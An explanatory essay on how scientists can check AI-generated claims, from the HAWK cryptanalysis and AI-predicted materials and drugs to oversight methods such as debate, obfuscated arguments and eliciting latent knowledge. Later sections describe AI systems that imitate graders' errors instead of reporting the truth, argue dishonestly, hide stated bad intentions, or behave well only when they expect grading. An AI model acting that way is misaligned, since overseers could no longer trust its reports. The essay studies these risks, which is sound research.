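HAWK was a candidate for a new US standard for digital signatures, which let a computer confirm who sent a message. Its designers wanted it to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Mythos Preview model found a much faster attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The attack uses a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that nobody had exploited before. For the smallest version of HAWK, it cuts the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps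 to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

Mythos worked as a team of agents with occasional human guidance, but the check would be the same if an oracle had written the attack. Someone creates a key, gives the attack only what a real attacker would have, and sees whether it recovers the secret key. This leaves little room for a loophole, because a wrong key doesn't work. Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June, a month before the announcement, and also published demonstration code. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the designers helped to verify the attack. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that they then withdrew HAWK from the competition.

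Larger HAWK keys are still impractical to break, so the claim about them rests on mathematical analysis. Doubling the key size would restore the intended security but remove much of HAWK's appeal.

Anthropic's other main result was much harder to check. Mythos found an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, that has 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling. The attack is 200 to 800 times as fast as the previous best, but nobody can run it because it requires the encryption of 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker. Mythos took about a week to find it, and two researchers who were not experts in cryptography then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

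## Checking claims about nature by experiment

Scientists can test most claims about nature in some way, even claims they can't prove or run on a computer. But an experiment costs money and takes time, and chance affects its result. It also usually tests a consequence of the claim rather than the claim itself.

Suppose the oracle tells the chemist that a compound slows pulmonary fibrosis. She has no patients to try it on, so she tests a prediction that follows from the claim. If the compound works, mice with scarred lungs should have less scar tissue after taking it. Researchers usually cause the scarring with bleomycin, a cancer drug that damages the lungs. These scars often fade on their own, whereas patients' scars get worse. A compound could therefore pass the test by speeding up a recovery that doesn't happen in patients. A compound that works in people could also fail the test because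 mice break it down faster.

Chance affects the result because mice vary in how they respond. Suppose the compound reduces scarring by half a standard deviation (a measure of how much scarring varies between animals). She needs about 50 treated mice and 50 untreated ones to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this effect and a 5 percent chance of passing a useless compound. If the effect is half as large, she needs about 200 in each group.

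How long she waits, and what she still doesn't know afterwards, depends on the kind of claim:

| Claim | Usual test | Time to an answer | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A protein has this shape | X-rays or an electron microscope | Weeks to years | How the protein moves and what it does in a cell |
| These elements form this crystal | Make it and measure it with X-rays | Days to weeks | Whether it is new, and whether it is useful |
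| A drug slows lung scarring | Cells, then animals, then patients | Days in cells, years in patients | Rare side effects, longer use, other kinds of patient |
| A clean-air law will cut lung disease by 2060 | Wait and count | Decades | What would have happened without the law |

Robots can shorten some of these times. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a laboratory that took two hours to test 30 catalysts for turning carbon dioxide into other chemicals. But a two-hour test can't show whether a catalyst still works after a year, and robots can't shorten the wait to check a prediction about 2060.

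### A thousand candidates

An oracle can produce hypotheses much faster than anyone can test them. Suppose it gives the chemist 1,000 compounds, of which 10 really work. Her test passes 80 percent of those that work and 5 percent of those that don't:

10 × 0.80 = 8 true passes

990 × 0.05 = 49.5 false passes

Only 8 of the roughly 58 compounds that pass the test, or about 14 percent, work. The test passes only one in twenty useless compounds, but nearly all the compounds are useless, so false passes outnumber true ones.

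If she puts the compounds that passed through a second, independent test with the same error rates, 6.4 true compounds and 2.5 false ones remain on average, which raises the share that is real to 72 percent. A third test would raise it to 98 percent, but she would have lost about half of the compounds that work.

Running the cheaper test first can save money. If a test on cells costs $200 and one on mice costs $10,000, testing all 1,000 compounds in mice costs $10 million. Testing them all in cells first, and then only those that pass in mice, costs about $775,000.

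This depends on the tests having different sources of error. Suppose both tests measure light, and half of the false passes come from compounds that glow under the lamp. Those compounds pass every time, so only about 20 percent of the compounds left after two tests are real hits. Repeating the same test on the same machine can therefore make the chemist very confident in a false hit.

An oracle that ranks compounds well helps more than another test would. If its top 100 include all 10 compounds that work, and she tests only those 100, 64 percent of the passes are real after one round. But an oracle that only suggests more compounds lowers the share of passes that are real. With 10,000 candidates, of which 12 work, a single test leaves her with about 509 passes, and only 2 percent of them are real.

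She won't know in advance how many candidates are true, but she can estimate the number from the second round. If every candidate that passed the first round were true, 80 percent would pass again, and if none were, 5 percent would. In the example with 1,000 compounds, about 15 percent pass again, so she can conclude that most of the positive results from the first round were false.

### Blind tests against unpublished results

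Sometimes the experiment has already been done but its result is not public. Since 1994, the organisers of a contest called CASP have asked laboratories for proteins whose shapes they have recently measured or soon will. Teams predict how each protein folds using only its sequence of amino acids, the small molecules that make up the protein chain. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured shapes. As with hidden forecasts, nobody can adjust the outcome to fit the prediction.

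AlphaFold 2 won the 2020 contest by a wide margin. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reports that AlphaFold 2's typical error in placing the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

A contest like this tests the predictor as a whole, but a biologist who looks up a protein that nobody has measured wants to know how far to trust that one prediction. AlphaFold gives every amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how well the predicted distances to nearby atoms would match a measured structure. Predictions that score above 90 are usually very accurate. If the score is below 50, the predicted shape is too unreliable to use, and that part of the protein often has no fixed shape.

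The confidence scores are informative but not perfect. Terwilliger and colleagues (2023) compared predictions directly with X-ray data in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*. Many matched very closely, but some parts with very high confidence scores were wrong, including in how large sections of a protein were turned relative to each other. The contest also covers only proteins that some laboratory managed to measure, so it gives less information about those that no one has been able to measure. Even with a correct shape, our chemist would still need to find out whether a compound will bind to her protein and stop the scarring.

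More general systems have passed similar tests, though on far fewer questions. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which researchers asked Google's system how certain pieces of DNA that carry genes for antibiotic resistance spread to so many species of bacteria. The researchers had already worked out the answer but had not published it. After two days, Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding that these pieces use the tails of many different viruses to get into new bacteria.

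An extended version of Co-Scientist has since made a numerical prediction of this sort. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall et al., 2026) reports that the system predicted the patterns that engineered *E. coli* form as they swarm across a dish at different doses of a chemical. The predictions matched unpublished laboratory measurements.

These are good results, but they are weaker evidence than CASP, which scores every team on dozens of proteins, including those the team gets badly wrong. In the antibiotic case, people who already knew the answer chose one question and wrote the background for it, and it's hard to know how much their wording narrowed the search.

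### Disputes over new materials

To test a prediction of a new material, researchers mix the elements, heat them, and see whether the predicted crystal forms. They have argued for three years about what such experiments showed, even though the procedure seems simple.

The predictions come from large databases of calculated energies. A compound counts as stable if no combination of other compounds made of the same elements has lower energy. In 2023, Google DeepMind's GNoME added 2.2 million crystal structures that were stable by this test when compared with previously known compounds. It listed almost 400,000 of them as stable after also comparing the new structures with one another.

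In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) checked some of this list without making any of the compounds. They picked 10 entries at random and found that each matched a known crystal structure, usually with similar elements swapped in. They also found that more than 41,000 entries, about 11 percent of the list, contain highly radioactive elements, some of which exist only in tiny amounts. They concluded that there was "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful at once.

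Ten entries are a small sample. Even if a quarter of the list had new structures, a random ten would include none of them about 6 percent of the time. Cheetham and Seshadri also grant that finding new compositions within known structures can be impressive. Their more serious objection is that the calculations assume absolute zero, where similar atoms can settle into separate positions. In a hot furnace, such atoms usually mix at random. Many of GNoME's entries differ from known compounds only in this improbable ordering.

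The same issue decided the argument about A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days. The laboratory identified each product by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays at particular angles, producing a pattern of lines, and software compares this pattern with the one the predicted crystal should give.

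Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed the same X-ray patterns in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that none of the compounds was new. They thought that roughly two thirds were probably known compounds with mixed atoms, and that chemists had already reported most of the others. In their view, a crystal in which two metals share positions at random is a different compound from one in which each metal has its own positions.

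In *Author Correction*, published in Nature in 2026, A-Lab researchers Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say that "new" meant new to their prediction software, not necessarily new to science. After reanalysing the patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of 40 successes and called the other 4 inconclusive. They also dropped one compound that had been in the software's training data by mistake.

The two sides mostly disagree about what counts as success. By A-Lab's definition, which accepts partly mixed versions of a target, the robots made 36 of 57 compounds. That is a real achievement in automation but poor evidence of discovery. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends that each study state whether it reports a design, a material someone has made, a measured property or a confirmed claim. Doing so would have avoided much of the argument.

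The best recent test used a stricter definition. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, chose 34 compounds of three elements each that major databases list as stable or nearly so, and melted the ingredients together in an electric arc. They then looked at what had formed:

| Outcome | Compounds |
|---|---|
| The predicted crystal | 6 |
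| The right composition in a different ordered crystal | 2 |
| Mixed atoms where the prediction had order, or another random mixture | 11 |
| Several separate substances | 11 |
| Nothing they could identify | 4 |

Only three of the 34 were previously unreported compounds that formed ordered crystals with a predicted structure. Three of the eight in the top two rows were already known. The team discovered this only after a more thorough literature search, partly because one database had labelled a known compound "theoretical". Checking that a compound is new therefore requires a literature search as well as an experiment.

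For some compounds the test was inconclusive. In a mixture of aluminium, iron and cobalt, the prediction specified where the iron and cobalt atoms should sit. But these two metals scatter X-rays almost identically, so the extra lines that would reveal the ordering would be at most 0.04 percent as strong as the strongest line. The ordered and disordered versions therefore fit the measurements equally well. Failures to make a compound are also ambiguous, because some compounds may need a lower temperature, or more than the week at 1,000 °C that the researchers gave some of their samples.

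Di Gianluca and colleagues found that a different choice of compounds would have given them a much higher success rate. Eleven of the 34 had a low predicted chance of mixed atoms, were stable according to one of the databases, and passed a calculation of whether the crystal would hold together when its atoms vibrate. Eight of those eleven formed, and none of the other 23 did. This filter looks very good partly because the researchers tried it on the compounds they had used to devise it, so it needs a test on new ones. Success rates also vary widely between groups. An earlier group they cite, working in a single well-understood chemical family, made 15 of the 16 new compounds it attempted, while another group made none of 15, so an average success rate for "AI-predicted materials" would leave out most of what a chemist needs to know.

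Co-Scientist's successor has run into the same identification problem. Schmidgall and colleagues connected it to a partly automated reactor, and it designed a safer way to make an MXene, a material built of very thin layers. The reactor produced a layered material that resembles the target, but the researchers still need further experiments to confirm how its atoms are arranged.

### Drugs that work in a dish

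Tests on cells are fast, and AI systems' suggestions have done fairly well in them. Gottweis and colleagues had Co-Scientist search 2,300 approved drugs for ones that might also treat cancer. Oncologists chose five from its top 30 suggestions for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and three of the five stopped leukaemia cells from growing. The system then proposed drugs that nobody had tested against the disease, even in the laboratory. Experts picked three of these, and one, KIRA6, worked.

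It would help to know how many drugs picked at random would have done the same, since plenty of drugs stop cells growing if the dose is high enough. Gottweis and colleagues dealt with part of this by including TK6, a line of human blood cells that are not leukaemia. They measured how much KIRA6 it took to halve each line's growth:

| Cell line | KIRA6 needed (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
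| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (not leukaemia) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

KIRA6 kills leukaemia cells, but it is worse at killing some of them than other blood cells. KG-1a cells are 18 times as sensitive to the drug as the comparison cells, which is promising. But HL-60 and MOLM-13 cells need about 5 and 10 times as much of it as the comparison cells do, so a dose that treated those leukaemias would probably do a lot of damage elsewhere.

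Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that good results in cells don't guarantee success in patients, and another of the drugs, binimetinib, shows why. It stopped most of the leukaemia cell lines at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar, but in an earlier clinical trial it had done little by itself for patients whose leukaemia had resisted or returned after other treatment. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead. This might work, because untreated leukaemia may be more sensitive to the drug. But if researchers try a hypothesis on a new group of patients after each disappointing result, it can take a very long time to rule out.

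They also report a test closer to our chemist's interests, in which Co-Scientist proposed drug targets for liver scarring and experts chose three. In organoids, small clumps of lab-grown human liver tissue, drugs aimed at two of these targets reduced scarring without poisoning the cells. An organoid is a better stand-in for a liver than a layer of identical cells, but it has no blood supply or immune system.

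Robin, the system from FutureHouse, searched for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, *Robin*, 2025). It reasoned that certain cells at the back of the eye clear away debris by swallowing it, but do this less well in people with the disease, so a drug that made them swallow more might help. Robin suggested drugs, people tested five and then ten more, and Robin analysed the results. The best drug was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

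By Robin's analysis, ripasudil made the cells swallow 7.5 times as much as untreated ones, while a human analysing the same experiment got 1.75 times. A machine records how brightly each cell glows, and the analyst has to decide which cells to count. Ghareeb and colleagues note that such choices vary between analysts and between runs of the AI. Both analyses favour the drug, but they would lead to very different expectations about a patient, so for this sort of claim the analysis of the experiment also needs to be checked.

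Robin had also recommended feeding the cells the debris they meet in the eye. The researchers used beads instead because they had some available. The experiment therefore showed that ripasudil helps cells swallow beads over three hours. For ripasudil to improve eyesight, the cells must also swallow more real debris, keep doing so for years, and thereby slow the disease.

With ten candidates in a round and a 5 percent false positive rate, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one useless drug passes. Luck is a less likely explanation here because the best drug in the first round works the same way as ripasudil. In *Robin*, which announces the version published in Nature in May, Ghareeb (2026) adds that the team has tested Robin's findings in cells taken directly from human eyes. Robin has also proposed a second candidate, KL001, which has never been given to a person. The researchers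 accept that any such treatment still needs animal tests and clinical trials (Nature Asia, 2026).

### Measurements and interpretations

Someone also has to interpret the data from experiments, and AI systems seem to be worse at this than at the calculations. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) present Kosmos, an agent that takes a dataset and an aim, works for up to 12 hours and writes reports in which every statement cites either a paper or a piece of analysis. They asked experts to check 102 statements from three reports without seeing Kosmos's code or citations.

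| Kind of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 85.5% |
| Claims from the literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretations combining the two | 57.9% |
| All statements | 79.4% |

The percentages imply that there were only 19 interpretations, 11 of them right. With so few, the true rate could be anywhere from about 35 to 80 percent. The drop is still plausible, because an interpretation can be wrong even if the facts it is based on are correct.

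In one of its better runs, Kosmos analyzed measurements of chemicals in the brains of mice that researchers had cooled, which protects the brain from injury. It correctly found that the brain was building up certain molecules, and nine of its top fifteen chemicals matched those in the researchers' unpublished analysis. It then argued that the brain was recycling old material rather than making these molecules from scratch. But the data showed only how much of each chemical was present at a single point in time, and Mitchener and colleagues point out that ruling out new production would take measurements over time.

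The overall accuracy of 79.4 percent is not very useful to someone who wants the conclusion. If a conclusion requires one correct analysis, one correct claim from the literature and one correct interpretation, and errors are independent, it is correct about 41 percent of the time. "Accurate" is also a fairly weak standard. An analysis counts as accurate if an expert could get the same result from the same data, which doesn't show whether a new experiment would produce that result.

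### An enzyme system without a known function

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, which bacteria use to fight viruses and biologists have adapted to edit genes. Hunt (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that, as of early October, nobody knew what the new system does.

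The announcement's several claims need different checks. Anyone with the databases can confirm within minutes that the DNA is there and looks like CRISPR. To learn what the enzymes do, biologists have to make them and test them. Until someone finds a function, the discovery is only a promising lead. A failed test may only mean that the biologists tried the wrong thing, since an enzyme that did nothing to DNA in one test tube might cut it readily once a missing partner molecule is added.

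No experiment can settle the rest of the dispute. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told reporters that the reported discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. He didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but he suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) covers the same objections. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists can't read them.

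The dispute over who found the enzymes first matters to anyone using the case as evidence of what AI can discover, though it doesn't affect how well the enzymes work. Settling it would take dated notes from Copenhagen and a full record of the instructions people gave the agents.

### A drug in patients

The most advanced test of an AI-discovered drug is in pulmonary fibrosis, the chemist's own disease. The drug, Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, blocks a protein called TNIK and is meant to slow the disease.

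*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reports an earlier 12-week trial with 71 patients. The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured how much air patients could force out after a deep breath. This rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 in the 17 who took a placebo. Because the groups were small, the true average change could plausibly have been anywhere from +11 to +186 millilitres with the drug and from −116 to +76 with the placebo. These ranges overlap, so the apparent benefit could have been due to chance.

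A much larger trial is now under way. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had received a dose. The company calls the trial the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. Phase 3 is usually the last stage before approval. According to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, 320 patients at 47 hospitals in China will take either the drug or a placebo for a year, and neither they nor their doctors will know which. The main measure is how fast their lung capacity declines. The lead investigator expects approval in three to four years if all goes well.

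Even then, the trial will have tested something narrower than what patients want to know. A slower decline in lung capacity usually means a longer life, but 320 people followed for a year are too few to measure survival precisely or to reveal a side effect that occurs in one patient in a thousand.

The result also won't show how good the AI is at finding drugs. If rentosertib works, the system has produced at least one good drug. If it fails, that won't show the system is worse than human researchers, because many of the drugs they discover also fail. CASP could score AlphaFold on dozens of proteins in a few months, but measuring an AI's success rate with drugs as precisely would take dozens of trials like this one.

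## Answers that no direct test can settle

The rentosertib trial will take years, but it will give the doctors a measurement. For some questions scientists would like to ask an oracle, they will never get a measurement, or will get one only after they have had to act on the answer.

The chemist has a question like this about how pulmonary fibrosis begins. The cells lining the air sacs may fail to repair themselves after small injuries, or the immune system may keep attacking the lung and cause the failed repair. By the time doctors diagnose a patient, the disease has usually been developing for years, so nobody can watch it begin. Suppose the oracle writes her a sixty-page argument, in 200 steps, that the repair theory is the better explanation, and she has to decide whether to believe it.

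It is similarly hard to test whether a research direction is sound. A funder learns how the chosen programme went, but never sees what the rejected one would have produced. It is also hard to know whether an AI design will stay safe, because developers can't put the system in a position to do serious harm to see what happens.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls such work "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for a good answer and which people misjudge in systematic ways. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory corrected them. The chemist needs some way to judge her sixty pages before later experiments or theories reveal any errors in them.

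### Is checking easier than finding?

Many AI researchers hope that a person can check an argument they could never have written. Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but little time to check whether it works. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has similarly argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit.

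John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks these examples are misleading. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (Wentworth, 2024), he expects that if he researched his chair, keyboard or refrigerator in depth, he would usually find flaws that make his life worse and would have been worth paying to avoid. He didn't know to look for these flaws when he bought the products, so the manufacturers had little reason to fix them. He expects the same problem with alignment research that people delegate to AI.

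He has also pointed out that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can decide for every program whether it stops. The usual answer is that the buyer can demand evidence. If she receives a program that might run forever, she can send it back and ask for one that obviously stops. This works well for programs, but she has to know what good evidence would look like.

Commenters on Wentworth's post objected that he had misdescribed Christiano, who claims that checking is easier than finding, not that it is easy. Christiano's claim is enough if the chemist is choosing between the oracle's argument and one she could write herself. But before she commits ten years to the repair theory, she needs to know whether the argument is right.

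Her sixty pages offer some support for each side. Suppose a critic tells her that step 31 relies on a study in which nearly all the patients smoked, and that the result reverses without them. She can confirm this in an afternoon, although she might never have noticed it herself. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike describes the same method for software, in which one model points out possible bugs and a person only has to decide whether each is real.

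But to accept the argument, she needs to know that none of the 200 steps has such a flaw. Suppose there are 190 steps in which she would notice a mistake. If the oracle makes one mistake in a random step, she has a 95 percent chance of catching it. If someone has searched through many arguments for the one she finds most convincing, the mistake is much more likely to be in one of the other ten steps. The argument may also have a flaw she wouldn't recognise as one. For example, the repair theory could explain how scarring starts but not why it continues, and only an explanation of why it continues would help her patients.

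Christiano seems to be right about claims that an argument is flawed, and Wentworth about claims that it is sound. A critic's failure to report a flaw is a reason to accept the argument only if the critic would probably have found any flaw in it.

### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems to be such critics. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a person decides which one won. Each is rewarded only for winning, so each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes.

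The judge has to check only one step of the argument. The system defending the repair theory splits its case in half, and its opponent says which half it disputes. The defender then splits that half, and the process repeats until a single step is left, which takes twenty rounds for an argument of a million steps. If the judge finds that this step fails, the defender loses.

Irving and his co-authors used complexity theory to work out which questions debate could help a judge settle. With one adviser, a judge who can do only a modest amount of checking can settle questions in NP, where a "yes" comes with evidence that is quick to check. With two ideal debaters, the same judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it took. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

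The gain comes from claims about every possible case. For example, to show that a move wins a board game, one has to show that it works against every reply. A single adviser could never list all the replies, but an opponent with a reason to win will choose the most damaging one. Wentworth thinks people can't check claims of this kind.

The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly with unlimited computing power, that the question breaks down into steps with definite answers, and that the judge gets the last step right. Bowkis and colleagues, who include Irving, doubt that the last two assumptions hold for fuzzy questions. The debate may narrow to a single step such as "how much does this mouse study tell us about people?", and experts may disagree about that too. Dividing the question still helps if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often they are.

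Putting the pieces back together is also difficult. Suppose ten studies favour the repair theory, and each would do so with a probability of 3/4 if the theory is true and 1/4 if it is false. If the chemist thought both theories equally likely beforehand and treats the studies as independent, the odds for the repair theory are

3¹⁰ = 59,049 to 1

Now suppose all ten used the same stain, and there is a 10 percent chance that this stain makes any scarred lung look like a failure of repair. In that case, all ten studies would favour the theory whether or not it was true. The odds are then

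(0.9 × 0.75¹⁰ + 0.1) ÷ (0.9 × 0.25¹⁰ + 0.1) = 1.5 to 1

None of the ten studies misreported anything. A good opponent would point out the problem with the stain if it knew about it, but Bowkis and colleagues worry most about shared weaknesses that nobody has identified. They say existing forms of debate have no satisfactory way to combine such evidence.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Debate can fail even when every step has a definite answer. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described "obfuscated arguments", which are long arguments containing a flaw that neither debater can locate.

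For example, a debate might be about a 600-digit number that is the product of two 300-digit primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no factors other than 1 and itself, divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these ten claims is false, but it would have to factor the number to say which, and that may be far beyond its ability. If it guesses, the dishonest debater divides the chosen range into ten again. The honest debater would have to guess correctly about 300 times in a row to reach a factor.

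Here the judge could run the quick test herself, but most scientific questions have no such test. She also can't side with a debater just for insisting that an argument has a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest debater could say the same about any long, sound argument.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy in 2025. One system, the prover, divides its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability and doesn't have to pick out the false one. The prover then chooses one of these estimates and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the example, an estimator that doesn't know where the factor is can give every range the same chance of containing it. The prover can't exploit this unless it knows more about where the factor is. The honest side can therefore win with about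 as much computing power as its opponent.

This works only for arguments that are stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the steps don't change the conclusion much. A chain of 1,000 steps that must all be true is not stable. If an estimator lowers each step from certain to 99.9 percent, and treats them as independent, the probability of the conclusion falls to

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.37

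A true theory supported only by long, fragile arguments might therefore lose. That is a reasonable tradeoff for keeping false theories out, and scientists already prefer theories with several separate lines of support. But the stain example shows that lines of support can look separate when they aren't.

### Whether debate helps real judges

Most experiments on debate have used questions about a story that the debaters can read and the judge cannot. Julian Michael and colleagues reported in 2023 that people judging debates between human experts chose the right answer 84 percent of the time. When they heard only one expert, who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases, they chose correctly 74 percent of the time.

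In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the debaters with language models. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate and 60 percent without help. Weaker language models acting as judges were right 76 and 48 percent of the time.

These are large gains, but the judges' main problem was that they hadn't read the story, and the debaters could show them easily understood quotations. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with weak models judging stronger ones. Debate beat a single adviser throughout, but it clearly improved on judges answering alone only when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see. Results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics, where the judge had all the information but less ability than the debaters.

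The chemist can read every study the oracle cites, so her case is closer to the mathematics tasks. In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that a large team of average online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if they divided the task and listened to AI systems debate it. Physicists might have the same trouble evaluating the work of an AI far better at string theory than they are. He suggests testing this by keeping recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then having physicists from other fields try to reproduce the results with the model's help.

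### Systems that say what people would believe

The chemist could try to ensure that the system reports what it has worked out, instead of checking the answer. Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the main obstacle in 2021 and called the problem eliciting latent knowledge. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses internally but may not put into its answers.

Suppose a compound keeps the dye from sticking to scar tissue without reducing the scarring, so the slides look clean. A system that predicts the slides accurately must somehow represent the compound's effect on the dye. When the chemist asks whether there is less scar tissue, the system could use this information and answer no. It could also answer yes, as a chemist looking at the slides would.

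Training may not favour a system that reports the truth over one that imitates the people who mark its answers. People can mark answers only in cases they understand, and in those cases the two systems usually agree. Where they differ, it is often because the markers made a mistake. If 100 of 10,000 marked answers contain mistakes that a model could predict, a system that reports the truth matches 9,900 of them, while one that imitates the markers could match all 10,000. Better-informed markers would make fewer mistakes, but a system could learn to imitate them too, without any wish to deceive.

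In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk about Scientist AI, Bengio (2025) argues that a weaker guarantee is enough. His design separates claims from facts in the training data, so the statements labelled as facts should all be true. He imagines a predictor that sorts statements into true, false and unknown. From its training examples, it should learn to recognise what can be deduced from the data. At worst, it will learn to report only what people could have deduced, and answer "unknown" to the rest. It may therefore withhold something it could have told us, but people can trust it when it confidently labels a statement true or false.

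Most questions about the future have no certain answer, so Bengio asks about the probability of an outcome instead. For example, a user could ask whether the probability that a compound will harm someone, given all the data, is between 0.90 and 0.95. That question has a definite answer, which the system could find with enough computing power. The predictor can then learn to give correct intervals, and a user can treat a wide interval as a refusal to answer.

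This may well be enough for a guardrail, which can block anything the predictor is uncertain about. It is less useful to the chemist, because if the evidence doesn't settle which theory of scarring is right, an honest system will report that and she will still have to choose.

The argument also depends heavily on the labels. If someone enters "this lung has less scar tissue" as a direct measurement when the instrument only recorded less dye, the system is trained on a false record. With enough such entries, the system will again fit the training data best by saying what people would conclude from the slides, and its confident answers will be wrong in just the cases where she needs help. Recording "less dye" would avoid this, but someone has to realise that the difference matters.

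Bengio and colleagues consider the problem of eliciting latent knowledge only partly solved, because the network may still contain knowledge that it can't express in words. Their argument also relies on the untested assumption that factual statements keep their meaning in fields with few established facts.

When an audience member asked which part might be hardest, Bengio said the meaning of these statements might drift during training. He thought it shouldn't, but couldn't rule it out, and suggested checking that an ordinary language model would give the statements the same meaning. This check would catch a system that used "scar tissue" in an odd way, but it might miss one that used the term to mean whatever the dye shows, as most people do.

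### Calibration when nobody can keep score

If a well-calibrated oracle assigns a 90 percent probability to each of 100 statements, about 90 of them should be true. The chemist can check how many are true when the statements concern test results, but not when they concern the origin of a disease. She might still trust the oracle's 90 percent about the origin of a disease if it had always been well calibrated on statements she could check.

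The best evidence that calibration carries over comes from a study with a different aim. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train faults out of small language models, including answering confidently instead of admitting ignorance. The agents improved a 7-billion-parameter model on several public tests, including one of its stated confidence and one of whether it declines to answer when it should. A model trained with the best method also beat the untrained model on a set of science questions that the agents had never seen. Training against a single test did not produce gains that carried over, so the variety of tests seems to have mattered.

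This shows that better-judged confidence can carry over to a new subject. But the science questions had known answers, as any direct test of calibration requires. There is also some reason to expect problems on questions without known answers. Kosmos was much less reliable in its interpretations than in its data analyses, so someone who had checked only the analyses would have trusted the interpretations far too much.

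Carlsmith suggests that researchers train a system on easy problems, test it on harder ones they can still mark, and use the result to predict how it will do on problems they can't mark. The chemist could do something like this with old medical disputes that have since been settled, if the system's training data stopped before the answers came out. Bowkis and colleagues recommend similar tests, using finished research that the model hasn't seen, or questions that specialists can judge but other people can't.

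Such tests would be well worth running, but the last stage remains a guess, because scientists have settled only the disputes that turned out to have a test, and the others may be different. The method also fails if a system behaves well only on questions it predicts will be graded.

### Alignment research as a test case

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend, and it includes work that is easy to evaluate as well as work that is very hard. Carlsmith sorts it by how people judge the results:

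| Kind of work | How people judge it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | One agreed measure improves | Making a model flatter its users less often |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Testing whether punishing a model for stating bad intentions only makes it hide them |
| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | An overall case that a new design is safe |

He thinks people are fairly good at judging normal science but much worse at judging conceptual research, where disagreements last a very long time, as they do in philosophy.

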